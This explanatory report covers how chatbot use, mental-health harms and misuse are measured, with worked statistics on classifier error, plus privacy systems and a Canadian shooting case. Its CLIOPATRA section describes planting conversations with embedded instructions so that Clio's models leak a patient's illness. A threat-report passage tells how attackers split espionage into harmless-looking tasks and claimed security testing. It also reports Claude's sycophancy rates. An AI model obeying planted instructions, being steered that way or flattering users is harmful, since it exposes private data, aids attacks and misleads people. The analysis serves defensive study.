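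Surveys count people rather than conversations, and their figures are even higher. Gizmodo compared OpenAI's numbers with a survey by Common Sense Media, a children's media nonprofit, which found that about one in three teenagers used chatbots for social interaction and relationships. It also cited a study in which about half of adult users had used one for psychological support. These figures can be consistent with OpenAI's. If half of all users sought such support in 1 of every 26 conversations, and everyone had the same number of conversations, those conversations would make up 1.9% of the total.

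Anthropic's figure seems to double in a year because the categories differ. The 6% includes questions about careers and personal finance, while relationship guidance alone was about 0.7% of the sample. OpenAI classes a message as expressive only if the user wants neither information nor a task done. A message that describes a breakup and asks for help with a text would probably not count, but it could count as expressive in the four-country study.

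Usage rates also depend on the product. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic role-play, so the rate on Claude, under 0.1%, is a poor guide to the rate on apps built for it. OpenAI's Signals leaves out people who give their age as under 18, users who opted out of model training, deleted conversations and banned accounts. People who have intimate conversations may well be more likely to delete them or opt out. If so, OpenAI's figures understate such conversations, though nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

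### Learning from abuse

OpenAI removes banned accounts from its usage statistics, so the statistics largely omit the people who misuse ChatGPT most seriously. Companies describe such users in separate threat reports, based on investigations of particular accounts. The spam network that Tamkin and colleagues found through clustering was an early example of such misuse. Two cases that Anthropic published in 2025 were less familiar because the model carried out much of the crime itself.

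In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. Hackers had been asking chatbots for malicious code for years, but in this case the agent also helped break into networks, chose which data to take and analyzed victims' finances to set the ransom. Anthropic banned the accounts and built a classifier to detect this kind of operation.

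That November, Anthropic described a spying campaign against about 30 targets and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers had split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude it was helping a security company test its defenses. A classifier that checked each request separately could easily have missed the attack. Anthropic then expanded its detection of such attacks. Threat reports like these cover only the operations that a company caught and decided to disclose.

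### What companies choose to publish

The usage studies are also selective, because each company decides which questions to ask of its data and which answers to release. The companies have clear commercial interests. Fortune (2026) noted that Microsoft published its health study the same week it launched Copilot Health, a product for health questions. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) pointed out that growing personal use could help OpenAI's advertising business. The Independent counted the phrase "economic value" five times in OpenAI's ten-paragraph post about its 2025 study.

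OpenAI (2026) presented Signals as reliable evidence for a public debate otherwise driven by anecdotes. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which announced the first country-by-country figures that August, covered work tasks, image generation and growth among older users, but did not discuss emotional use. The downloadable data include a category for self-expression, but it is too broad to distinguish jokes from conversations about suicide. OpenAI has published estimates of mental health emergencies separately.

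Analyses that a company never runs, or runs but doesn't publish, are a larger concern than the accuracy of the published numbers, which nothing here suggests are false. Anthropic's 2025 study reported no clear negative spirals partly because it excluded delusions. Sharma and colleagues searched the same product for distorted beliefs and found them.

Companies have also published unflattering results, including signs of dependence among ChatGPT's heaviest users and Claude's 38% sycophancy rate in conversations about spirituality. These results deserve more trust than flattering ones because a company gains less by exaggerating them. Publishing them can still partly serve the company's interests, however. Anthropic announced its sycophancy rates together with a newer model that did better.

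Outsiders can check some of the broad findings. The four-country study also found that most use was personal in all four countries, and *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) found that the share of donated conversations about health ranged from 5.4% in Pakistan to 11.6% in Brazil. But the 1,252 donors are a tiny, self-selected fraction of more than a billion users, so a pattern confined to a few heavy users could easily be absent from the data. OpenAI held the account records, so Phang and colleagues could find such users, follow them for months and compare their survey answers with their conversations.

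The studies are therefore better evidence that a use or behavior exists than that it is rare. A low figure would be more convincing if outsiders had chosen the question and the category in advance, with a commitment to publish whatever the result. Anthropic's 2026 pilot let outside groups write the questions, but the company still ran the analysis and decided which results to release.

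## Estimating how common a rare harm is

A harm that affects one user in a thousand is hard to count, even for a company that holds every conversation, because a small detection error can produce more false cases than true ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the best-known attempt, estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot.

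ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, a column in a technology newsletter, converted OpenAI's percentages to 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with suicidal plans or intent, and 1.2 million with a potentially unhealthy attachment. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs* added these up to nearly three million people. But OpenAI had noted that some users show more than one type of risk, so the total could be between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap completely, and 2.96 million, if they don't overlap. HTWorld's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) wrongly included suicidal thoughts in the 0.07% figure for possible psychosis or mania, although OpenAI counted them separately.

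### Weeks, messages and years

OpenAI also gave each figure as a share of messages, which is lower: 0.01% for psychosis or mania, 0.05% for suicide and 0.03% for attachment. If 10,000 people each send 30 messages in a week, OpenAI's rates imply that 7 people and 30 of the 300,000 messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about four such messages per affected person. As with companionship chats, longer conversations raise the message share even if the number of people in crisis stays the same.

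The two suicide figures also use different definitions. The share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, whereas the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent.

Neither figure measures how many people are affected in a year. Suppose the same 800 million people use ChatGPT every week. If the same 1.2 million of them discuss suicidal plans each week, the yearly share is also 0.15%. If a completely different group does so each week, the yearly share is 52 × 0.15% = 7.8%, or about 62 million people. The actual share is somewhere between these two, and finding it would require following accounts for a year and counting each person once.

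Platformer hoped for updated figures within six months or a year, to show whether OpenAI's changes to the model had made a difference. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million but gave no new rates. In October 2026 the company released figures on teenagers, summarized in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). These measured time spent, not distress, and showed that fewer than 2% of teenagers used ChatGPT for more than three hours straight. Any new rates may be hard to compare with the old ones, since OpenAI warned that its definitions and methods would keep changing.

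### When most flags are false

OpenAI uses automated classifiers to find these conversations, and the classifiers can miss true cases or flag conversations that aren't cases. OpenAI did not publish their sensitivity (the share of true cases they flag) or specificity (the share of non-cases they leave unflagged) alongside its estimates.

If 0.07% of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, that is 700 people. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would flag 630 of them. It would also wrongly flag 0.1% of the other 999,300 users, or about 999 people. So 61% of the flags would be false, and the flagged share of users would be 0.163%, more than twice the true prevalence.

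OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the unsafe conversations. Similarly, even a very accurate test for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI's estimate for messages about psychosis or mania is also 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the classifier above would correctly flag 90 messages in every million and wrongly flag about 1,000.

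If the error rates are known, they can be used to correct the estimate. The flagged share is the sum of the true and false flags:

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for prevalence gives

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this is (0.001629 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) ≈ 0.0007, which recovers the 0.07%. But a small change in the specificity changes the result a lot. The next table applies the formula to the same flagged share of 0.163%, with sensitivity still at 90%.

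| Assumed specificity | Estimated prevalence | People among 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 99.95% | 0.126% | About 1 million |
| 99.90% | 0.070% | 560,000 |
| 99.85% | 0.014% | About 115,000 |
| 99.80% | Below zero | Impossible |

An error of 0.05 percentage points in specificity can therefore nearly double the estimate or cut it by four-fifths. An error in sensitivity matters much less. Assuming 80% instead of 90% raises the estimate only from 0.070% to 0.079%.

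Measuring specificity well enough takes a lot of labeled data. With about 15,000 confirmed non-cases, the margin of error around 99.9% is roughly 0.05 percentage points, which spans the table's first three rows. Reducing the margin to 0.01 points would take about 384,000 non-cases. Specificity can also change with how people use the product. If more users wrote fiction about psychosis and specificity fell to 99.85%, the flagged share would rise by almost a third even if the number of ill users stayed the same.

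Counting users instead of messages also compounds the classifier's false positives. Suppose that a user counts as a case if the classifier flags any of their messages that week, and that it wrongly flags only 1 harmless message in 10,000. A healthy person who sends 30 messages then has about a 0.3% chance of counting as a case (1 − 0.9999^30), which is about four times OpenAI's figure for psychosis or mania. Heavy users would look less healthy simply because they send more messages that could be misclassified.

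OpenAI did not say whether its 0.07% was the raw flagged share or a corrected estimate. If it was the raw share, the specificity must have been at least 99.93%, or false flags alone would have exceeded 0.07% of users. At exactly 99.93%, every flag would be false. If every flag was correct but the classifier caught only half of the cases, the true figure would be 0.14%. The estimate is good evidence that such conversations occur among hundreds of millions of users, but outsiders can't calculate its margin of error.

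### Checking a sample by hand

People can check a classifier by reading conversations, but only a small number of them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up with millions of messages. Reading a simple random sample would waste most of the reviewers' time, because among 400 users chosen at random, the expected number with signs of psychosis or mania is 0.28.

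Stratified sampling makes better use of reviewers' time. Analysts divide users into groups, or strata, by classifier score. Reviewers read a random sample from each group, and the analysts weight each result by the size of its group. In the example of a million users, suppose that reviewers read the conversations of 400 of the 1,629 flagged users and confirm 155 cases. The analysts would estimate that 155/400 × 1,629 ≈ 631 of the flagged users are true cases, close to the actual 630.

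The other 998,371 users include the 70 cases that the classifier missed. If reviewers check 1,000 of these users, they will probably find no cases, which would only put an upper bound on the number missed. If a proportion p of users are cases, the chance of finding none among n users is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so finding no cases among n users gives a 95% upper bound on p of roughly 3/n. For 1,000 users, the bound is 0.3%, or about 3,000 missed cases. Finding none among 10,000 users would lower it to about 300.

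Sampling a middle group separately can narrow this range. Suppose a lower threshold picks out another 20,000 users, including 60 of the 70 missed cases. Reviewers who check 2,000 of these users can expect to find six cases, which gives an estimate of 60 for the group. For the remaining 978,000 or so users, the analysts still have only an upper bound. That bound assumes a random sample and reviewers who recognize every case. If reviewers miss half the cases, the bound doubles.

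OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature lets adults name someone whom the company may notify if the user seems to be in danger. Automated systems and trained reviewers both take part in detection, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). Reviewing only the conversations that software has flagged can remove false alarms, but it won't find the cases that the software missed.

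Testers can look for missed cases by planting conversations whose content they know. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, Common Sense Media's testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to parents. None of these accounts produced an alert. If 12 were valid, independent tests, the 95% upper bound on the alert rate would be about 22%. The approximation 3/n gives 25%, which is slightly too high because n is so small.

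OpenAI disputes that the tests were valid. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news story based on a Reuters report, quotes a spokesperson as saying that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests may have ended before then. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. Only accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics produced any. Even in a valid test, a missing alert doesn't prove that the classifier missed the conversation, because the failure could have happened between detection and notification.

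### Distress, risky replies and harm

OpenAI's percentages count signs of distress or attachment in conversations, not bad replies or people whom ChatGPT harmed. The 0.15% with suicidal plans or intent includes people whom ChatGPT persuaded to call a helpline as well as any whose plans it encouraged. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help.

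OpenAI also measured replies, but mostly in relative terms. It estimated that recent changes had cut by 65% the rate at which replies about suicide and self-harm fell short of its standards. Without the starting rate, readers can't tell whether this was a drop from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million users received one reply on these topics a week, the changes would leave 42,000 bad replies a week in the first case and 4,200 in the second.

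OpenAI reported absolute scores for a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. But OpenAI had chosen conversations that were likely to produce bad replies and warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, so the 9% failure rate is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails suicidal users.

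Even experts don't fully agree on which replies are bad. When clinicians rated replies for OpenAI as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had each flipped a coin. A more precise classifier cannot settle these disagreements, because someone first has to decide which replies it should count as bad.

Akpinar and colleagues counted instances of eight behaviors in the model's replies, including claiming to have emotions, presenting the chatbot as a substitute for human relationships, and promising to agree with the user regardless of the evidence. In their best detector, a classifier that needs little compute picks out suspicious replies, and a language model then classifies only those. On a human-labeled test set, 86% of the detector's flags were correct and it caught 76% of the true cases, averaged across the eight behaviors.

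These numbers come from a test set in which the behaviors were deliberately made common. When the team ran four detectors on the same 10,066 WildChat replies, the share flagged ranged from 0.4% to 3.8%, depending on the detector. Nobody had labeled the whole sample, so the researchers could not tell which figure was closest to the truth, and they warn against treating any of them as the prevalence in the wider population.

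The type of conversation also affected accuracy. In excerpts from the companion app Replika, only about 38% of the cheap classifier's flags were correct, compared with 76% on the original test set. A language model used alone flagged 27% of the Replika replies for claiming to have a physical body. Most of the flagged replies contained role-play stage directions between asterisks, such as a description of a hug. These could be read as claims to have a body or as play, and the prevalence estimate depends heavily on whether researchers count them.

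A count of risky replies doesn't show how many users were harmed, because a risky reply may not harm anyone. The same limit applies to Sharma and colleagues' count of Claude conversations that carried a severe risk of false beliefs.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define risk as expected harm, which is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over all outcomes. By that definition, OpenAI's two 0.15% figures could represent very different risks, since a suicide attempt is worse than most attachments to a chatbot. Banerjee and Raju propose a statistical model that would continually estimate risk from a system's interactions, but someone would still have to supply each harm's severity.

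### A self-harm count that rose more than 5,000-fold

Mengesha and colleagues found 2 self-harm entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025 in the public AI Incident Database, and tried to estimate how many conversations these entries reflected. They considered only US users who had sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Because one entry may describe a single person or thousands, they first used a language model to assign each entry a range of cases. These ranges gave a minimum of 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025, a rise of four to five orders of magnitude.

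Two of the 12 entries for 2025 account for almost all of that increase. One used a statement by OpenAI about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the other used an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote various harms. The increase therefore mostly reflects what organizations published in 2025. The OpenAI entry also treats users' distress as if it were harmful behavior by the chatbot. Because the total includes only published figures, this way of counting also makes companies that disclose them look worse than companies that don't.

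A second database shows that repetition can have a similar effect. The team found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025 in the OECD's incident monitor. After they removed duplicates and articles that combined many cases, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The main estimate rose far less, from about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's 0.15% to their estimates of weekly US users of all major chatbots, which grew from 34 million to 243 million over the two years. This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then assumed that chatbots responded badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% during August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

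Harm per conversation thus fell from 60% to 33% while use tripled. The framework classifies this combination as "mitigating", and the team gave that classification a 59% probability, compared with 10% for "escalating" and 32% for no clear classification. But the fall in harm per conversation restates the assumed failure rates. The team took those rates from OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests and applied them to every other company's chatbot. If the true rates in ordinary use were a tenth as high, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, and the trend would be the same.

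Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a constant bias cancels out when years are compared. This holds only if the bias is constant, and here both the share of users discussing suicide in 2024 and the failure rates on other companies' products are guesses. The estimate is useful mainly because it separates growth in use from changes in the chatbots' behavior. For harms as private as this one, the team recommends surveys and company data over incident reports.

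### What a baseline would add

Many people have suicidal thoughts or psychosis without using a chatbot. Platformer cited figures from the National Alliance on Mental Illness showing that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year and that 12.6% of those aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. These rates are much higher than OpenAI's 0.15%, but we can learn little about ChatGPT from the comparison. The survey figure covers serious thoughts of suicide among young Americans over a year, while OpenAI's covers explicit signs of planning or intent among users worldwide in a week. People may also disclose things in a survey that they would never type into a chatbot, or the reverse.

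A useful baseline would match ChatGPT's users by age and country and use the same definition and time period. Age matters especially for psychosis. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites RAND data showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice, and these are the peak years for psychosis to begin, so many first episodes will follow chatbot use by coincidence.

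*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) draws on the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers searched the notes of patients with a psychotic disorder for AI-related words, then read the matches. In 28 patients, or 0.013% of everyone who received mental health care, the notes described chatbot use that had made psychosis worse. For 17 of the 28, it was their first psychotic episode.

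Bergson and colleagues write that their Vanderbilt figure "converges" with OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. The numbers are close, but they measure different things. The Vanderbilt figure is the share of psychiatric patients, over more than three years, whose clinicians recorded that a chatbot had made them worse. OpenAI counted possible signs of psychosis or mania from any cause, including in people who were ill before they used ChatGPT, so its figure could be 0.07% even if chatbots had no effect on psychosis.

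The Vanderbilt figure is probably too low, since clinicians who never asked about chatbots would have had nothing to write down. A Danish study of health records found a clear rise in notes about potentially harmful chatbot use. In NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*, Østergaard, one of the researchers, attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff and says that many more cases have probably gone undetected. Counts from clinical records, like those from incident databases, can therefore rise when people start looking, even if the harm has not become more common.

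Even a perfectly matched baseline would leave the cause uncertain, because people who are becoming ill may use chatbots more. In UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, the psychiatrist Sarma calls this a "chicken and egg" problem, which a joint study with Stanford aims to investigate. Knowing whether symptoms or heavy use came first could help settle the question, but OpenAI's weekly percentages don't include that information.

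The same gap affects claims that a safeguard works. In its 2026 figures on teenagers, OpenAI reported that users paused or stopped within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations with a reminder to take a break. 凤凰网 notes that the company presented this as a sign of success. But some of these teenagers would have stopped anyway, and only a comparison with similar conversations without a reminder could show how many.

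A baseline would at least show how many suicides to expect if chatbots had no effect. If 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, a group of 800 million people would have about 80,000 such deaths a year, and some of those people would have talked to ChatGPT shortly before they died. If the chatbot raised the rate by 1%, it would cause 800 more deaths a year, but an increase that small would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year variation in suicide rates.

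## Privacy, data retention and human review

To count how many people talk to a chatbot about suicide in a year, a company has to keep their conversations and link them to accounts. Someone also has to read chats that the company's classifier did not flag to find out how many cases it missed. Many users believed those chats were private. Anthropic checked a sample of 5,000 Claude conversations and found that about 10% contained details that could identify a person, a small group or an organization.

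### Clio's four privacy layers

Clio lets Anthropic's researchers study these conversations without reading them. Tamkin and colleagues describe four layers of protection. First, the model that summarizes each conversation has instructions to omit private information. Second, Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. Third, the model that names and describes each remaining cluster also has instructions to omit private information. Fourth, another model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster in which it finds private information.

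Anthropic measured how well this worked on the 5,000 conversations. A model scored the text at each stage from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). A score of 3 meant the text narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand people, which the researchers considered acceptable. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2. After the first layer, about 1.5% of the summaries (roughly 75) scored that low. None of the final cluster descriptions scored below 4.

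The scoring model was 98% accurate on 1,237 test examples, about half of which contained invented private details. But finding no leaks in one sample doesn't rule them out. If the 5,000 conversations had formed 100 clusters, the 95% upper bound on the share of clusters with leaks would still be about 3%. The layers also rely on similar models, so a detail that one model doesn't recognize as private may get past the others. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that a description can also expose a community without identifying anyone in it.

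In its help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, Anthropic promises that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations and never analyzes a specific individual's behavior. That promise covers research into broad patterns. Safety investigations keep small clusters, let a small authorized team trace them to accounts, and skip the final audit. Some members of that team may read conversations flagged for breaking Anthropic's rules.

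To ban the spam network that Clio exposed, Anthropic had to know which accounts belonged to it. Research runs can also help with enforcement, but less directly. When one reveals rule-breaking, Anthropic gives its safety staff the grouped results but not the conversations.

### An attack using planted conversations

Anthropic's audit measured accidental leaks. *CLIOPATRA*, by researchers at University College London, the University of California, Riverside, and Google, tested whether an outsider could deliberately cause a leak. The team added an invented medical chat to 1,000 public conversations and ran its own copy of Clio on them. The attacker knew the supposed patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the illness.

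The attack exploits the minimum cluster size. If the minimum is 50, the attacker plants 49 chats that resemble the patient's. If the patient's chat joins them, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio publishes a description of it. Otherwise, Clio discards the cluster. The planted chats also contain instructions for Clio's models to mention the illness in the description, where the attacker can look for it.

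The researchers repeated this for 100 invented patients. With Claude models running the system, the most successful version of the attack identified the illness in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for a model that guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone. The 39% includes some lucky guesses, because the attacker guessed whenever the descriptions revealed nothing.

A more cautious attacker, who answered only when a description matched the patient, gave an answer in 17% of cases and was right every time. This result is more worrying because the attacker knows which answers to trust. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, up to 65%, which matches the cautious attack on a version of Clio running Qwen models rather than Claude, which Anthropic uses.

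The attack weakened as the number of conversations grew. In these tests, the attacker knew five symptoms, and the cautious version worked on 26% of patients among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The answers it gave were still always correct at 100,000 conversations.

Clio's final layer, an auditing model, gave no protection when tested separately on 163 clusters, produced with four families of models, whose descriptions had revealed an illness. It approved all of them and gave the top privacy score to more than half. Its output cited the absence of names and described age, gender and symptoms as common details, but the combination of these details was enough to pick out the patient.

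When the researchers reported the problem, Anthropic commented on how feasible the attack was, acknowledged the risk and described defenses it was exploring, including better filtering and tighter access to Clio. In August 2026, Anthropic argued that planting conversations was possible but "far out of proportion to the reward." It publishes the dates of a study's sample only afterward, and planted chats would have to be selected in random sampling and then pass human review.

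Sampling is a serious obstacle to this attack. Suppose a study draws 250,000 conversations from 100 million, giving each a 1 in 400 chance of selection. To get 49 planted chats into the sample, the attacker would need to send about 19,600. The patient's own chat would also have only a 1 in 400 chance of being selected. If the attack then worked 2% of the time, the overall chance of success against that patient would be about 1 in 20,000.

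*CLIOPATRA* counters that Anthropic now runs studies for outside researchers, who know the design in advance and could misuse or share it, and that abusers already send AI services very large numbers of automated messages. The outside testers, a team at Imperial College London, failed to identify users from the pilot's results, but they worked from the finished clusters and did not test planted chats.

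This attack looks like a small danger to someone whose conversation might end up in a large study, and Anthropic's plan to raise the minimum cluster size should reduce it further. With a minimum of 1,000 users, the attacker would need chats from 999 accounts in the sample. The model that names the cluster reads 50 random summaries, so there would be only a 5% chance that the patient's was among them. But this safety comes from the difficulty of the attack and the size of the sample, not from the instructions to omit private information, which failed when someone worked against them.

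### Differential privacy and Urania

Differential privacy limits mathematically how much one person's record can change the probability of any published result. The limit holds however clever the attacker is and whatever else the attacker knows. Let M be a procedure that involves some randomness, and let x and x′ be two collections of conversations that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

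Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance. With ε = 0.1, adding the widow's conversation can make any result at most 1.11 times as likely, plus δ. The factor rises to 2.7 with ε = 1 and to about 72 billion with ε = 25, a limit so high that it guarantees almost no privacy.

*Urania*, from researchers at Google, applies this definition to a system like Clio:

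1. As in Clio, models turn a summary of each conversation into an embedding.
2. A clustering algorithm calculates the cluster centers with random noise added, so that no single conversation can move a center by a revealing amount. The system then assigns each conversation to its nearest center but never publishes the assignments.
3. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips any cluster whose noisy size is below a threshold.
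4. For each remaining cluster, a model reads a sample of the conversations and picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent.
5. A model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone, without seeing any conversation.

Steps 2, 3 and 4 each use up part of a privacy budget, and the parts add:

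ε(total) = ε(centers) + ε(sizes) + ε(keywords).

If the centers use an ε of 1 and the other two use 0.5 each, the total is 2, and one conversation can make a result at most e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely, plus δ. Only the clustering step contributes to δ. Step 5 adds nothing to the total, because a calculation that uses only protected results can't reveal more than those results do. Choosing the keywords from users' conversations would add to the total, but a developer can avoid this by using public data.

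The privacy budget covers one conversation, so a person with several conversations in the data is less protected. For someone with 40, the ε of 2 becomes 80.

*CLIOPATRA* also tested its attack on Urania. With Claude models and ε = 25, the cautious attacker's answers were right 48% of the time, compared with 100% against Clio, because Urania's noise sometimes put an unrelated disease into a description. At ε = 50, they were right 65% of the time. The researchers chose these very weak privacy settings for the comparison and would not recommend them for real use. Stronger settings need more noise, and Urania already covers fewer topics than a system without noise.

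This protection works against a safety team looking for something rare. Suppose a finding could appear in the results only if the data contained conversations showing a certain new harm. Without any such conversation, the probability of publishing the finding is zero. With one, the definition allows at most δ. Applying the definition again for each further conversation gives, for m of them, a maximum of

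δ × (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((m − 1)ε)).

With differential privacy set to ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the chance of reporting a harm is at most 0.001% if it appears in one conversation, about 0.09% if it appears in five and about 13% if it appears in ten. Better models cannot raise these limits, because a method that reliably reported a single alarming conversation would break the privacy guarantee.

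Urania's fixed list of keywords can also hide uses that nobody anticipated. The list might contain "grief" and "role-play", but it probably has no word for talking to an imitation of a dead spouse if nobody has thought of that use. The description would then read like one of ordinary bereavement or fiction.

Differential privacy is suitable for publishing common patterns. It doesn't limit what the company keeps or reads, and because its results protect every individual, a safety team can't use them to identify which account to investigate.

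### How long companies keep conversations

A harm that takes months to recognize is easier to trace if the early conversations still exist. In 2025 OpenAI kept ordinary ChatGPT conversations until the user deleted them, then normally removed them within 30 days. If a user deleted an embarrassing or frightening exchange in March, an investigator normally couldn't retrieve it in June.

A copyright lawsuit interrupted that practice. The New York Times, which was suing OpenAI for using its articles, argued that deleted chats might contain evidence, such as signs of users getting around its paywall. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those its users had asked it to delete. The order covered the free and individual paid versions of ChatGPT and much of the traffic from software developers,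 but not the versions for large businesses and universities, or customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data.

OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users, but a court can override a promise to delete a conversation for as long as the conversation still exists. The people whose deleted chats OpenAI kept had no part in the dispute. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended that September, though the chats it had already set aside remained available for the lawsuit. It stored them separately for legal purposes, so the order did not give its safety researchers a larger archive.

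In August 2025, Anthropic began asking users of its free and individual paid plans to let it train models on their chats. If they agreed, it would keep their data for five years and use it partly to improve the classifiers that detect harmful use, according to Plushcap (2025), a site that summarizes company blogs. If they declined, the existing 30-day period still applied. If a conversation was flagged for breaking its rules, Anthropic could keep it for up to two years. Google deleted activity in its Gemini chatbot after 18 months by default, but it could keep a chat for up to three years if a human reviewer had read it, even if the user deleted it.

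| Company | Consumer chats under the rules of 2025 | Longer retention |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Legal or security reasons |
| Anthropic | Five years if the user allows training; otherwise a 30-day period | Up to two years for flagged chats |
| Google | 18 months by default; users can change this | Up to three years for chats that reviewers have read |

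Keeping flagged chats longer helps a company investigate harms it already knows how to flag. But the first examples of an unknown harm will mostly be in unflagged chats. Keeping those chats too means storing a great many harmless conversations, which hackers could steal and courts could demand.

Business customers usually get stronger protection. Anthropic's change did not apply to its Claude for Work business plan or to companies that build on its models, and Clio's published research also excludes business customers. Safety investigations using Clio do include some traffic from Anthropic's API, though not from organizations with zero-retention agreements. These agreements protect trade secrets and medical records but weaken oversight. If a company builds a companion app on another company's model under such an agreement, the model's developer may have no record of what the app's users experienced.

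### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Five victims were students at the local secondary school and one was an educational assistant there. Ten days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) was among the first reports of the ban.

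OpenAI described what happened in a letter to Canada's AI minister from its vice president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to alert the police. They banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because they found no "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

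In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo urging Canadian ministers to regulate chatbots, Owen and Hayes (2026) write that a company's system had flagged a user's conversations several times, and that employees had debated whether to contact the police before the company's leaders decided against it.

After the ban, she used ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who came back, but the company found this account only after the police released her name, and then shared it with them. Linking the two accounts sooner might have required collecting more information about everyone who opens an account, such as the device they use.

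By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria with advice from mental health and law enforcement experts. Reviewers could now refer a case even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account under the new criteria.

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, then asked OpenAI to reexamine every message it had flagged in the past year and consider whether to refer it to the national police (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). The company can review only the messages it has kept. Such a review can also put users back under suspicion if reviewers cleared them under an earlier standard.

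### When a company should call the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company reviews flagged conversations. Classifiers and other software flag a conversation, and trained reviewers read it along with the surrounding messages and any pattern in the user's earlier behavior. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people. As of August 2025, it did not refer suicide and self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

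Anthropic and Google also allow staff to read some conversations and disclose information in emergencies, but OpenAI's criteria have received far more public scrutiny because of Tumbler Ridge.

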